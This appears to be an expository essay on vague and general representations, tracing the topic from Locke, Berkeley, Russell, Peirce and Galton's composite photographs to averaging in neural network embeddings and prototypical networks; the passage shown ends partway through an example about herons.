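# Vague and General Representations: From Averaged Images to Usable Abstractions in Minds and Neural Networks

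## What vague, particular and general mean for a representation

A general representation is a word, image, memory or list of numbers that stands for a kind of thing, such as dogs or triangles, rather than for one particular dog or triangle. Philosophers have long asked how a mind that only meets particular things comes to have such representations. Psychologists later studied the question with experiments, and it now comes up again for artificial neural networks, which learn to sort pictures and words into categories from large numbers of examples. One recurring idea is that generality comes from averaging many similar experiences, which preserves what they share. But averaging also blurs the details that differ, so the result may be only a poor likeness of each thing it fits.

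Someone who has met a friend a few hundred times can usually picture the friend's face, but the image tends to have an average expression and little detail, as Bertrand Russell observed in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). It might be a poor memory of one meeting, or it might represent the friend in general rather than on a particular day. If the friend looks like many other tall men with beards, it might even represent tall bearded men. Inspecting the image won't show which of these it represents, because the same blurred image could represent any of them.

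Photographs raise the same puzzle. Francis Galton, a Victorian scientist, made composite portraits by superimposing photographs on a single plate. He made them from groups of people and also, as *Embodying genre* (Ponzio, 2023) notes, from one person at different ages. Russell proposed that a blurred image becomes general when the person who has it also has images of particular occasions and knowingly contrasts it with them. Whether he is right depends a good deal on what "vague" and "general" mean, and writers have used these words in several ways.

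### The basic terms

A representation is anything that stands for something else and that a person or system can use in its place, such as a map, a name, a memory image or a pattern of activity in a network. A category is a set of things that someone or something treats as alike. An instance is one particular thing that falls under a category, or one occasion of meeting that thing. The second sense matters for the face, because the friend is an instance of the category "person" but also a sort of category, with each meeting as an instance.

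Psychologists distinguish two ways in which memory could hold a category. A prototype is a single summary of the category's central tendency, often its average. An exemplar is a stored memory of one instance, which a person compares with new things in order to classify them. (Russell uses "prototype" in an older sense, for the original that an image copies. Here it always means the summary.)

In a neural network, the representation is usually an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an input. A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each colour at each point. The first layer multiplies these numbers by adjustable weights, adds the products in many different combinations, and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's results. The embedding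 is the output of a late layer, often several hundred or a few thousand numbers. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the network's final answers, and as a side effect, inputs that call for the same answer tend to get similar embeddings. Researchers can treat each embedding as a point in a space and measure how far apart two inputs lie.

### Locke's triangle and Berkeley's line

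John Locke gave the classic version of the problem in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*. He asked how general words get their meaning, since everything that exists is particular. His answer was that a general word is the sign of a general idea, which the mind makes by leaving out what distinguishes the particulars. His best-known example is the general idea of a triangle. It has to cover triangles of every sort, so it cannot be equilateral, isosceles or scalene, and must be "all and none of these at once". Locke admitted that such an idea takes some effort to form. He also thought that forming general ideas set humans apart from animals.

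In a reply that Russell quotes at length, George Berkeley said he had tried and failed to form abstract ideas of the kind Locke described. Any man he imagined was white, black or tawny, and tall, short or middling. He could picture a hand without its body, because a hand can exist without a body, but he could not picture motion that was neither fast nor slow, because there is no such motion. Berkeley added that if this kind of abstraction is what distinguishes humans from animals, many people we consider human would have to be classed as animals.

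Berkeley denied only that there are *abstract* general ideas. He accepted general ideas, which he took to be particular ideas that stand for all others of the same kind. For example, a geometer showing how to cut a line in two equal parts might draw a black line an inch long. The proof doesn't depend on the line's color or length, so whatever the geometer proves of this line holds for every line. The line becomes general by standing for all other lines, without any change in its appearance.

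The first half of Berkeley's reply is less trustworthy than the second because it rests on his report of his own imagery. The remembered face already counts against it because, as Russell objects, images are usually copies of several similar originals, not of one definite original. An image can therefore fail to settle which of several things it depicts. This doesn't vindicate Locke's triangle, since a blurred triangle is still a definite smudge and not something with contradictory angles. Russell's objection doesn't affect the second half of the reply, that generality lies in how someone uses a representation. But an inch-long black line could stand for itself, for all lines, or for all black lines, and Berkeley says little about what makes the geometer take it one way rather than another.

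David Hume described a mechanism for general ideas in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). A person who hears the word "triangle" may imagine one particular equilateral triangle, but the word also revives a habit of recalling other triangles, not yet in mind, when they are needed. If the person then hears that the three angles of a triangle are always equal, scalene and isosceles triangles come to mind and show that the claim is false. Russell treats Berkeley's view and Hume's as essentially the same, and they do agree on what an idea is. But Hume's version adds a way to test from the outside whether an idea is working as a general one. If the counterexamples never come to mind, the person was thinking only about one equilateral triangle.

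### Three senses of "vague"

Hume's test concerns generality. Vagueness is harder to pin down, because the word has at least three established uses and they come apart.

The first sense of "vague" is Russell's. He wrote in 1921 that even our image of a single event is vague to some degree, because the event could have varied within certain limits without the image varying recognisably. Russell (1923) gave a stricter definition in *Vagueness*. A representation is accurate when its parts and relations correspond one to one with those of the thing represented, as when each town has its own dot on a map and "west of" becomes "left of". It is vague when the relation is one-many, so that a single representation fits several different things. A photograph so smudged that it could equally be Brown, Jones or Robinson is vague. A small-scale map is also vague, to a lesser degree, since roads with slightly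 different bends would have produced the same line.

Vagueness in this sense comes in degrees, and perfect accuracy is a limit that nobody reaches. It is also a relation between a representation and what it represents, since neither is vague by itself. As a piece of paper, the smudged photograph is exactly as definite as a sharp one, and there are no vague objects for it to depict.

Let *r* be whatever process turns an occurrence *s* into an image *r*(*s*). The image is vague to the extent that other occurrences *s*′ produce images *r*(*s*′) indistinguishable from *r*(*s*), and the more varied those occurrences are, the vaguer the image. "Indistinguishable" here has to mean indistinguishable *to* someone or something. This is a fairly natural notion for people, but embeddings need more care because almost any two photographs will produce lists of numbers that differ in some decimal place.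 An embedding is vague between two dogs if nothing that later uses it, such as a further layer or a separate classifier, responds to the difference.

Russell thought vagueness was at bottom a matter of physics. Men who look quite different at two feet look alike at two hundred yards, and we can infer a distant photograph from a close-up much more reliably than the reverse. He also saw an advantage in vagueness. The belief that a man is tall is more likely to be true than the belief that he is between 6 ft 2 in and 6 ft 3 in, because more possible facts would make it true. But the vaguer belief is less useful. A glass of clean water and a glass full of typhoid bacilli look the same to the naked eye, so believing that a glass contains water doesn't tell a drinker whether it is safe.

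The second sense, which most philosophers now have in mind, concerns borderline cases. If a man loses his hair one strand at a time, he isn't bald at the start and is bald at the end, but no single hair makes the difference, and for a while in between there seems to be no definite answer to whether he is bald. Russell discusses this case too, along with shades that may or may not count as red, and adds that the range of doubtful cases has no sharp boundary either. Faulkner explains in *Russell and Vagueness* (2003) that the modern debate is mainly about whether "John is bald" is neither true nor false when John is a borderline case, or somehow both.

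Borderline vagueness and Russell's kind can each occur without the other. The balding man is still a borderline case even when we can see his head clearly and have counted every hair. The smudged photograph may fit Brown, Jones and Robinson and definitely not fit their bearded neighbour; it then has several candidates but no borderline cases.

Russell did not keep vagueness and generality apart. Early in the 1923 paper he explains that "This is a man" is a general statement because Brown, Jones or Robinson could each make it true, and that it is vague only because some prehistoric specimens are neither clearly men nor clearly not. Shortly afterwards he defines vagueness as a one-many relation and illustrates it with a photograph that could be of any of the three. By that definition "man" is vague merely because it applies to more than one man. According to Faulkner, nearly every commentator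 has noticed this problem. Timothy Williamson, whose book *Vagueness* (1994) is a standard work on the topic, accuses Russell of backsliding from his own distinction, though *Russell's Leibnizian Concept of Vagueness* argues that a single theory can cover both parts of the paper.

The complaint looks fair against the 1923 definition on its own. Counting the things a representation fits cannot distinguish the vague from the general, because both fit many things. Faulkner points to a better criterion in the 1921 book. A word is general when its user understands that it applies to many objects because they share some property. It is vague when it applies to many objects only because the user has not noticed that they are distinct. On this account, a vague word and a general word could apply to exactly the same objects, and the difference lies in whether the user can tell those objects apart.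 If a child calls every man with glasses "Daddy", thinking he is the same person each time, the child's word is vague. An adult's phrase "man with glasses" is general, even though it may cover the same people.

The third sense comes from a 1905 paper by the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce, which Awbrey (2009) transcribes in *C.S. Peirce on "General" and "Vague"*. General and vague signs both leave something open, and the chapter *Peircean Semiotic Indeterminacy and Its Relevance for Biosemiotics* describes the difference between them as one of who has the right to fix the meaning further. A sign is general to the extent that it leaves that choice to the interpreter. When a speaker says "Man is mortal", the listener may pick any man. A sign is vague to the extent that it withholds the choice from the interpreter, which in conversation normally means that the speaker keeps it. Peirce's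 example is "A man whom I could mention seems to be a little conceited." The listener may suspect that he is the man, but the speaker can still deny it.

Peirce gives a plainer version in a 1908 manuscript, *MS 611-15*. If someone is asked what he is talking about and replies "Something", he is very safe as long as he sticks to simple claims, because something is white and something is black. If he replies "Whatever you please", almost anything he says will be wrong, because it is false that whatever you please is white and also false that whatever you please is black.

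Peirce's 1905 paper states the same contrast by saying that the principle of contradiction does not apply to the vague and the principle of excluded middle does not apply to the general, in a passage that Awbrey also quotes. In modern notation, ∃*x F*(*x*) and ∃*x* ¬*F*(*x*) can both be true, while ∀*x F*(*x*) and ∀*x* ¬*F*(*x*) can both be false. As the chapter on Peirce points out, nothing follows from this about sentences that lack a truth value.

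Peirce's vague sign need not be blurred. The speaker with the conceited acquaintance may know exactly whom she means. It is not obvious how this sense would apply to a memory image or an embedding, since neither involves a speaker who is holding something back, although the same chapter does try to extend Peirce's account to biological signs that no mind produced. His *general* sign is easier to apply to such representations. Berkeley's geometer does something close to it when he draws an inch of black line and invites the reader to put any other line in its place.

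From here on, "vague" is used in Russell's sense, including the 1921 criterion. A vague representation fits many instances because it does not distinguish them. A general representation stands for a kind, and whoever has it uses it as distinct from any single instance of that kind. A particular representation stands for one instance.

### Sharp but general, blurred but particular

How vague a representation is depends on how many different things it fits, but whether it is particular or general depends on what it stands for. What it stands for can change while the picture stays the same.

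How sharp an image is doesn't determine whether it is general or particular. The artist who painted the robin in a field guide may have worked from one bird and made every feather crisp, but readers use the picture to identify robins in general, including those with scruffier tails. This makes it sharp and general, like Berkeley's line. A blurry security camera frame of a man leaving a shop would fit hundreds of men, but it is still particular, because a detective uses it to look for the one man who was in front of the camera. Better equipment would make the frame less vague without making it more general, and blurring the robin wouldn't make it more general either.

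The blur in the remembered face is evidence only of how wide a range of appearances the image fits. We can tell what the image stands for from how the person uses it. Two people might be asked how a friend looked last Tuesday. One consults the average image and sincerely answers, "a bit tired". The other doesn't remember Tuesday but says the friend usually looks a bit tired. Their images may be identical, but only the first person has mistaken a summary of many occasions for a memory of one.

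## How averaging makes a composite, and what it loses

A mental image of a friend who usually looks a bit tired presumably comes from blending many sightings. Nobody can watch that blending happen in the mind, but Galton's composite photographs are a useful comparison because he made them from known portraits and recorded each step.

### Eight faces on one plate

In *Composite Portraits* (1879), Galton started with photographs of different people, about the same size and in much the same pose. To line them up, he laid a slip of brass with a window in it over each face. He turned the slip until one thread across the window passed through both pupils and a second fell halfway between them. Then he pricked two holes in the portrait, using the slip as a guide. When he hung the portraits one in front of another on a pair of pins through these holes, the eyes nearly coincided and the other features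 lined up closely enough for a composite.

Galton pointed a camera at the pack of portraits. If there were eight portraits, and copying one properly took an exposure of eighty seconds, he would uncover the lens for ten seconds, cover it, remove the front portrait, and expose the same photographic plate to the next one for ten seconds. By the end, the plate had received the full eighty seconds of exposure, an eighth of it from each face.

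Outlines that most of the faces shared came out dark and sharp, while one man's crooked nose, exposed for only ten seconds, left little or no trace. The outlines never coincided exactly, so the composite's outline was a band rather than a fine line. Galton compared it to the shot marks on a target, which cluster around the bull's-eye, more tightly when the marksmen are good. He concluded that the width of the band, or the amount of blur, measures how far the faces tend to deviate from their common type.

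This is true only for a given alignment of the faces. The eyes in Galton's composites are sharp, which he attributed to how he had hung the portraits, so their sharpness is not evidence that eyes vary less than chins. If he had aligned the faces by the chin, the chins would have been sharp and the eyes blurred.

Galton also checked whether the order of the portraits mattered. He combined three of them in all six possible orders, and at least four of the six composites looked closely alike. The others may have differed because he had given the later portraits in each set longer exposures. *Composite Portraiture* (1881) reports a cleaner test, in which four wafers photographed in four different orders gave identical results. Exposure time does affect the result, and Galton used it to give some components more weight than others. To reconstruct a historical figure's face, for example, he suggested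 doubling the exposure of a statue that seemed twice as trustworthy as another.

Galton had many other uses in mind, including typical portraits of races, comparisons of parents with their children, and forecasts of how a marriage would turn out. *Composite Photographs and the Quest for Generality* (Ambrosio, 2016) places the work in a larger project of "bettering" the British race through statistics and eugenics, the programme of selective human breeding that Galton founded. His first subjects were convicts, because he hoped to find the facial types that went with particular crimes. Sir Edmund Du Cane, the head of the prison service, had given him a large collection of portraits. According to Photoworks' *Francis Galton Family Composite*, these showed inmates of Pentonville and Millbank prisons.

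The composites of men convicted of murder, manslaughter and violent robbery were much better looking than the men. Galton said that their villainous irregularities had disappeared, and that what remained was "the man who is liable to fall into crime". In the discussion afterwards, Du Cane argued that if a class of criminals had some distinguishing feature, it would show up as a clear line. Hyde Clarke, also in the audience, objected that the averaging had removed the criminal characteristics and left an ordinary man. Clarke seems to have been right, since Galton himself said that the men's common humanity had prevailed, and nothing in the composites marks the faces as prone to crime.

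The paper also describes what happened when Galton had a composite of three faces engraved on wood for printing. Galton thought the photograph resembled all three men equally, but the engraving came out exactly like one of them, whom the engraver had never seen. He took this as proof that the composite was a true combination. The engraver had also unknowingly turned a vague picture, which fitted all three men, into a particular picture of one.

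### From plates to memories

In his Royal Institution lecture *Generic Images* (1879), Galton proposed that minds do something similar and that our general impressions rest on blended memories. He thought that a group of brain elements becomes easier to excite once it has been excited, and that memories blend when a single cause excites several such groups at once.

The biologist T. H. Huxley gave a more definite model in a passage of his book on Hume that William James quotes at length in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). If each of several experiences has ten parts, six that are always the same and four that are always different, repetition strengthens the six. The differing parts gain nothing, and because they all tend to come to mind together, they neutralise one another. Huxley called the result a generic idea and compared it to a photographic plate on which six sitters each get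 a sixth of the usual exposure. His example was an anatomist who studies several specimens of a new animal until its form appears to him in a kind of waking dream. The figure copies no one specimen and is more or less "a mean of the series". James accepted most of this, but he agreed with the French philosopher Hippolyte Taine that such an image is not by itself a general idea.

In Huxley's model, after twenty experiences, each of the six shared parts has occurred twenty times, and eighty odd parts have occurred once each. If we average the experiences, counting a part as 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent, each shared part has a value of 1 and each odd part 1/20. The odd parts are still in the average, but they are so numerous and so faint that none stands out.

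But this account only suits features that are either present or absent. Dog size varies by degrees, and averaging a hundred different sizes produces something closer to a medium size than to a faint clutter of sizes. When the German zoologist Richard Semon examined his own mental image of a dog, he found a medium-sized animal with general canine features and no marks of a particular breed.

Semon, unlike Huxley, held that the averaging happens at recall. In his theory, every experience leaves its own lasting trace, or engram, and repeating the experience adds a new engram without strengthening the old one. When something later revives many similar engrams, they act together, which he called homophony. *Richard Semon and Russell's Analysis of Mind* (Pincock, 2006) gives the example of someone who has woken a hundred times to a buzzer, the smell of coffee and darkness. That person has a hundred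 engrams, and the next buzz revives them all. Semon compared homophony to a "unisonant chorus" in which a listener may still make out the single voices (quoted in *Richard Semon's Theory of Memory*, Schacter, Eich and Tulving, 1978).

The main example in Semon's *Mnemic Psychology* (1909, translated 1923) is a house that its owner has seen from the same spot in snow, fog, sunshine and lamplight. If the owner thinks of the day he left it for good, he pictures it sharply, in that day's weather, but if he lets all the engrams act at once, he pictures a house with no particular illumination and many details missing. Similarly, most people can recall a very familiar song as a bare melody, neither sung nor played on any instrument, but it is much harder to separate a tune heard once from the voice that sang it. Russell quotes a similar passage from Semon about the remembered face of a close relative,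 which is generalised until attention settles on one occasion.

Semon also tried to demonstrate the process by viewing two slightly different postage stamps side by side, so that each eye saw only one. Where the designs agreed, the combined image was steady and sharp enough to draw. Where they differed, the two designs alternated and occasionally mixed. He supposed that with dozens or hundreds of competing memories, the differing details would simply be obliterated. He thought composite photographs were a striking but slightly misleading comparison, because the photographic plate is fixed while the memory image keeps changing.

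The difference affects what can be recovered afterwards. Once Galton has developed his plate, nobody can work back from it to the eight faces. On Semon's theory the individual traces survive, so a person can move from the blurred house to the house in snow and back. He can also compare groups of memories. Semon had seen one version of Böcklin's painting *The Island of the Dead* about a dozen times in Berlin and another several times in Leipzig. He could recall a single generalised picture, or compare the two groups and notice how they differed.

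Very little evidence supported any of this at the time. Schacter and colleagues found only one early experiment that directly tested any of Semon's ideas about human memory, and it concerned a different part of the theory. They call homophony "somewhat vague", but report that by the late 1970s most of the evidence on repetition favoured separate traces over the strengthening of a single one. That evidence supports the separate engrams, but doesn't show that generic images come from their joint action. Whether people store averages, instances or both became a question for later experiments.

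In a passage reprinted in Karl Pearson's *Life of Francis Galton* (1924), Galton wrote that mental composites are far blurrier than photographic ones and have a background full of faint, incongruous images. On a photographic plate, a large number of ordinary faces overwhelms an unusual one, but in memory "far too great weight is attached to what is strange and marvellous". Suppose someone has met nine placid dogs, which score 1 for fierceness, and one that bit, which scores 10. The fair average is 1.9. If the bite counts for nine times as much as each quiet meeting, the average becomes 5.5, which is far from the score of any of the ten dogs. Galton advised people to distrust general impressions and to count. His complaint about memory is plausible, but he offered no count to support it.

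### What the mean keeps

The average, or mean, of a set of instances is a natural summary because the sum of the squared distances from it to the instances is as small as possible. For example, three noses of 48, 50 and 55 millimetres have a mean of 51. The squared distances from 51 are 9, 1 and 16, which add up to 26. The sum is larger for any other number, such as 50, for which it is 29.

The same holds when each instance is a list of numbers, such as an embedding. Write *x*₁ to *x*ₙ for the instances, *m* for their mean and *c* for any other candidate summary. Then

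Σ‖*x*ᵢ − *c*‖² = Σ‖*x*ᵢ − *m*‖² + *n*‖*m* − *c*‖²

where ‖ ‖ is ordinary distance. To get this, write each *x*ᵢ − *c* as (*x*ᵢ − *m*) + (*m* − *c*) and multiply out. The cross terms vanish because deviations from the mean always add up to zero. The last term is zero when *c* equals *m* and positive otherwise, so the mean is the single point with the smallest total squared distance to the instances. (If we add up plain distances along a line instead of squared ones, the best summary is the median, here 50.)

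The smallest total, divided by the number of instances, is the variance. For the noses it is 26/3, or about 8.7, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 2.9 millimetres. The mean gives the middle of the blurred band in Galton's composite, and the standard deviation gives a rough idea of its width.

However, Galton's plate doesn't average lengths. It adds up the light at each point, so you have to read the mean length off the middle of a band. This works when the nose lengths cluster around one value. If half the noses were 45 millimetres long and half were 55, the plate would show two faint tips with nothing in between, although the mean would be 50. Galton knew that he needed portraits of the same general type, and warned that combining ill-sorted ones produces monsters.

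In the *Generic Images* lecture, Galton claimed that composites are "much more than averages" because they correspond to the whole statistical table and not just to the bottom line. This is partly right, because the blurred band in a composite shows the spread of a feature as well as its middle. But a composite loses the table's record of which features belonged to the same man. It shows a range of noses and a range of chins, but not which nose went with which chin.

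Averaging can lose everything that distinguishes two categories. Suppose we write a black shoe as 1 and a white shoe as −1, and describe a pair by the left shoe followed by the right. Category A contains the matching pairs, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and category B contains the mismatched pairs, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both categories have the same average, (0, 0).

In a photograph, both composites would show two grey shoes. Neither category contains a grey shoe, so the average belongs to neither. The composite of the odd pairs even looks like a matching pair. The blur doesn't distinguish the categories either, because each shoe varies between black and white by the same amount in both. All four pairs lie at the same distance, √2, from the shared average, so anyone who sorted pairs by comparing them with each category's average would have to guess.

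A relation between the features defines each category. The product of the two numbers in each pair is always 1 in category A and always −1 in category B. Averaging each shoe separately loses this relation.

Averaging preserves some relations. If every rectangle in a set is twice as long as it is wide, the average rectangle is too. But if every rectangle has an area of 12, the average generally won't. A 3 by 4 rectangle and a 2 by 6 rectangle average to 2.5 by 5, with an area of 12.5. Averaging is sure to preserve a relation only if the relation just adds features together or multiplies them by fixed numbers. Unlike the shoes, most real categories differ in their averages as well as in their relations, so an average can sort members correctly even if it has lost the relation that makes them members.

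### Why predicted video came out blurred

Neural networks can produce composites even when nobody designed them to. Suppose that a network is given a video of a ball rolling towards a post and has to predict where the ball will go. The ball bounces to the left (−1) half the time and to the right (+1) the other half, and nothing in the earlier frames shows which it will do. Training penalises the network by the square of its error. If it always predicts +1, the penalty is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2. If it always predicts 0, the penalty is always 1. The network therefore does best by predicting that the ball will stay at the post, even though the ball always bounces left or right.

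For any input, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the outcomes that could follow. If a ball could pass a post on either side and the error is measured at each pixel, that average is an image with a faint ball on each side of the post. With many possible paths, the ball becomes a smear.

Michael Mathieu, Camille Couprie and Yann LeCun described this problem in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* (2015). They trained networks to predict the next frames of video clips and found that squared error gave blurry predictions. They explained that when a pixel has two equally likely values, the value halfway between them minimises the loss, even if it almost never occurs. One of their remedies was adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell real frames from generated ones and the first learns to produce frames that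 the second mistakes for real. Blurry frames are easy to identify as generated, so this training pushes the first network towards sharper predictions.

Later generative models mostly removed the blur, though they still use averages. Many image and video generators use diffusion, which Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel made practical for images in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). The network learns to remove noise from pictures, and its training typically still uses squared error. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to estimate the clean picture behind it. The first estimate is a blurred average of many pictures. The program moves only a little way towards it before computing a new estimate, and repeats this many times.

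Suppose the network receives the ball's true position plus random noise of standard deviation σ. The best squared-error estimate from a noisy reading *z* is tanh(*z*/σ²), where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. If the reading is 0.9 and σ is 3, the estimate is about 0.1, close to the midpoint between the two sides. If σ is 0.5, the same reading gives an estimate above 0.99. As the noise shrinks, the average covers fewer possibilities, until the ball is on one side. Another run of the program, starting from different noise, may put it on the other side.

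A language model avoids the problem in another way, by assigning a probability to each possible next word and then choosing one. If "left" and "right" are equally likely, it picks one of them, never a word in between. In both kinds of model, variety that once appeared as blur within one picture now appears as differences between outputs. A single sharp frame is therefore a poor guide to how many outcomes the network allowed for.

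### Averaging somewhere better

Averaging pixels fails for fairly ordinary categories. The average of a photograph of a dog facing left and one of the same dog facing right has two faint heads, and it may differ more, pixel by pixel, from a third photograph of the dog than from a photograph of an empty lawn. Galton avoided this problem by choosing portraits in the same pose and aligning them by the eyes, but this doesn't work for photographs of a dog that may be running, asleep or half behind a sofa.

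A network trained to recognise dogs can do something like the pinning. It will probably give the two photographs similar embeddings, so their average will be close to both. This average only has to be closer to the embeddings of new dogs than to those of new cats, so it doesn't matter that it isn't a picture of a dog.

Jake Snell, Kevin Swersky and Richard Zemel built a method on this idea in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017). The task is to sort pictures into new categories after seeing only a few examples of each. Let *f*(*x*) be the embedding of a picture *x*, and let *S*ₖ be the set of examples of category *k*. The prototype of the category is the average of their embeddings:

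*c*ₖ = (1/|*S*ₖ|) Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ), with the sum taken over the examples in *S*ₖ.

The network gives a new picture a probability of belonging to each category, according to its distance from each prototype:

*p*(*k* | *x*) = exp(−‖*f*(*x*) − *c*ₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖*f*(*x*) − *c*ⱼ‖²), with the sum taken over all the candidate categories *j*.

Training repeats the test many times with other categories. Each round picks a handful of categories, averages a few examples of each, and has the network sort more pictures into those categories. The weights then shift so that pictures land nearer to their own category's prototype and further from the rest. Averages work as prototypes in the network's embedding because training penalises the network whenever they don't.

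On a standard benchmark of small photographs, the method chose correctly among five new categories about 49% of the time after one example of each and about 68% after five, compared with 20% by chance. Later systems do far better, but these results show that an average can be useful for categories that played no part in training. They also show some benefit from having several examples, since the "average" of one example is just that example.

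In the shoe example, an embedding can recover a category that was lost in averaging. Suppose a network keeps the two original numbers and adds their product as a third. The matching pairs become (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1), with an average of (0, 0, 1). The odd pairs become (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1), with an average of (0, 0, −1). A pair of black shoes now lies at a squared distance of 2 from the first average and 6 from the second, so the formula gives a probability of about 98% that it is a matching pair. A network with a single intermediate layer can learn a feature that separates the pairs as the product does.

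No pair of shoes has the embedding (0, 0, 1), because two zeros can't have a product of 1. The prototype therefore matches none of the instances it averages, just as Galton's composite portrayed no actual man. It still works because the relation that defines the category is now a separate feature with the same value in every member, so averaging preserves it.

All the difficult computation therefore happens before the averaging, and it can fail. A network trained only to tell black shoes from white ones does not need to compute the product. Given a few examples of matching pairs and a few of odd ones, it may well produce two nearly identical prototypes, and more examples would bring them closer together.

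## Russell's account of how a vague image becomes general

A system can use a prototype to sort shoes or photographs correctly even if the prototype doesn't represent a kind. Critics made a similar point about composite mental images long before neural networks, and Russell inherited the problem from them.

### Taine's trees

James quotes the French philosopher Hippolyte Taine on what he remembered of the araucarias, conifers also called monkey puzzles, that he first saw at Kew Gardens. Taine had looked at twenty or thirty trees, which differed in size, girth and the angle of their branches, and each had given him a precise sensation. He thought that four or five fairly distinct recollections remain the day after such an experience, and that these later fade too. Some years later he had only a vague sketch, from which he could still describe the plant's shape and colour.

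Taine called the sketch "the ore" from which we extract the general idea, and denied that it was the idea itself. He argued that the sketch, however poor, depicted a single tree, whereas his idea covered the whole class. He also argued that the sketch wavered, whereas his idea was clear and definite, since he never failed to pick out an araucaria among other plants. The argument from recognition is weak, because a blurred average can be good enough for picking things out. The argument about the class is better, because nothing in a smudged picture of one tree makes it represent the whole class.

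James concluded more broadly that a blurred picture is a single mental fact just as much as a sharp one, and that using either to stand for a class is a further mental function. Someone can have a poor image of an absent friend and still be thinking of that friend alone, or have a sharp image of one man and be thinking of all mankind. James attributed the difference to a "fringe" of felt relations around the image. In his chapter on conception, he added that ideas don't have to resemble what they are about, and that a person fully grasps what he means only if he can also tell what he doesn't mean.

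If James is right, a general idea doesn't need a special kind of picture. But "fringe" is little more than a name for whatever makes an idea general rather than particular. Russell tried to explain what that is without bringing back Locke's abstract idea.

### What Russell adds to the composite

In a 1919 paper that Faulkner quotes, Russell still said that we may think of dogs in general through a vague image, which then means the species. He read Semon that summer. According to Pincock, the experimental psychologist Adolf Wohlgemuth heard Russell lecture on memory in May and later lent him Semon's two books. By the time *The Analysis of Mind* came out, Russell thought that Semon's composite might, on its own, yield only something vague rather than something general.

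Russell asks his readers to imagine seeing a man on several occasions without knowing whether it was the same man each time. If they remember only a blended image of how he looked, and no single sighting, that image is vague. Suppose instead that they also have images of the separate sightings, clear enough to recognise as different from one another and as instances of the blended image. They will then feel that the blended image isn't adequate to any one sighting, and can use it as a general idea.

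Russell points out that this adds no new general content. The blended picture stays the same, and the only additions are particular images and their comparison with it. The theory is attractive because it assumes so little. It doesn't require the mind to contain the kind of image Berkeley rejected, a triangle that is neither equilateral, isosceles, nor scalene.

The theory does need memories of the separate sightings to survive, though, as they do on Semon's account but not on Huxley's.

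Russell requires images of single occasions to be only "relatively precise". His lecture on memory offers a way to measure precision, defining an instrument's degree of accuracy as the difference in its response divided by the difference in the stimulus, for small differences. An accurate instrument therefore responds very differently to slightly different stimuli. People also vary in accuracy, and Russell says that few Frenchmen can hear any difference between "hall" and "hole".

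The contrast therefore requires only that two remembered sightings differ in their effects on the person who remembers them. Seeing someone with an umbrella on Monday and without one on Tuesday may be enough, even if the face is blurred on both days. But if two sightings differ too little to affect the observer differently, none of his images can stand for one rather than the other.

### Smith and man

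Russell then offers another way to tell the vague from the general, based on the reactions that a word or image produces. It relies on his causal theory of meaning, under which a word or image means a certain dog if a person's past experience gives it much the same effects on him as that dog would have. If it has only the effects that all dogs share, it means dogs in general.

Russell's example of a vague word is the surname "Smith". Many men are called Smith, but a speaker who uses the name always means one of them. The word "man", by contrast, is general. Russell notes that we say "This is Smith" but not "This is man"; we say "This is *a* man". He admits in a footnote that "Smith" is a fully satisfactory example only for someone who fails to tell the various Smiths apart.

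Suppose Smith owes a shopkeeper five pounds, and the shopkeeper hasn't noticed that two of his customers have that name. He will ask for the money from whichever of them comes in next. If he knows only that *a man* owes him five pounds, he won't ask the next man who comes in to pay.

Russell gives no such example, and finds it hard to say what the difference in effects is. He suspects it is only the knowledge that the image represents no one individual. He compares this with the difference between remembering and imagining. Someone might have exactly the same picture of a beach in both cases, but remembering it also involves a belief about the past. Likewise, a general idea would be a vague idea accompanied by a certain belief.

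Russell's account contains two proposals. The first, which might be called the contrast test, is that an image is general if the person who has it compares it with images of its instances. The second, the belief test, is that an image is general if the person knows that it represents no one individual. Russell then describes his view as a single one, in which the presence of a judgement distinguishes a general idea from a vague one.

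### Ribot and the bear

Russell thought that the French psychologist Théodule Ribot held the same view, since Ribot wrote that the generic image is never a judgement and the concept always is. Ribot also claimed that intelligence progresses from the indefinite to the definite. In the passage Russell quotes, the generic image is the first thing to appear after perception and its immediate memory, and it is "a confused simplification" between the particular and the general.

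The contrast test gives a reason for this order. A toddler who responds the same way to every dog has no idea of a particular dog, because she doesn't distinguish it from the others. She has no idea of dogs in general either, because she has no separate dogs to contrast with her blurred one. She can form either idea only after she starts telling dogs apart. Russell compares a vague word to a jelly and a general word to a heap of shot, in which the pieces are already separate.

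Taine's memory of the trees went from precise sensations to a vague sketch, the reverse of the order Ribot describes. This needn't contradict Ribot, because an image can be vague for different reasons. The French speaker who can't yet tell "hall" from "hole" by ear has never noticed the difference, so for him the vague does come first. Taine noticed the differences between the trees and then forgot them. Ribot's claim is plausible for learning to discriminate, but it doesn't describe how the remembered face of a friend became blurred.

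If Russell is right about the toddler, reacting alike to many things is not enough for a general idea. He gives the example of a horse that behaves in a certain way whenever it smells a bear, even if the smell comes from a bearskin. These situations all contain the smell of a bear, which is a universal, the philosophers' term for something that many particular things can share. We don't say that the horse is conscious of this universal, and Russell sees no more reason to say it of a man who reacts to the smell by saying "I smell a bear".

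Russell imagines a machine, triggered by smell, that says "There is a dog" whenever a dog comes near and throws stones whenever a cat does. Using a general word correctly therefore doesn't prove that there is anything general in the mind. Someone who always says "dog" when he sees a dog knows the word's meaning in one sense. But he is conscious of the universal only if he reflects on which similarities the word requires and which differences it allows, and Russell thinks nobody ever finishes that task.

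### Where the two tests disagree

Suppose that four people walk past the same pond every morning and often see a heron there.

Anna can't recall any single morning and has only a composite image of a grey upright bird. Her image is vague by the contrast test, because she has nothing to contrast it with. By the belief test, it is vague if she takes it for the bird that lives at the pond, but general if a neighbour has told her that a dozen herons fish there, because she then knows that it represents no one bird.

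Ben remembers several herons vividly, including one with a limp and one swallowing a frog, but has never formed a composite image of them. The contrast test, as Russell states it, starts from a blended image, so it doesn't apply to Ben. Yet he may know that the limping bird is one heron among many, and use his image of it to think about any heron, much as Berkeley's geometer uses an inch-long black line to reason about any line.

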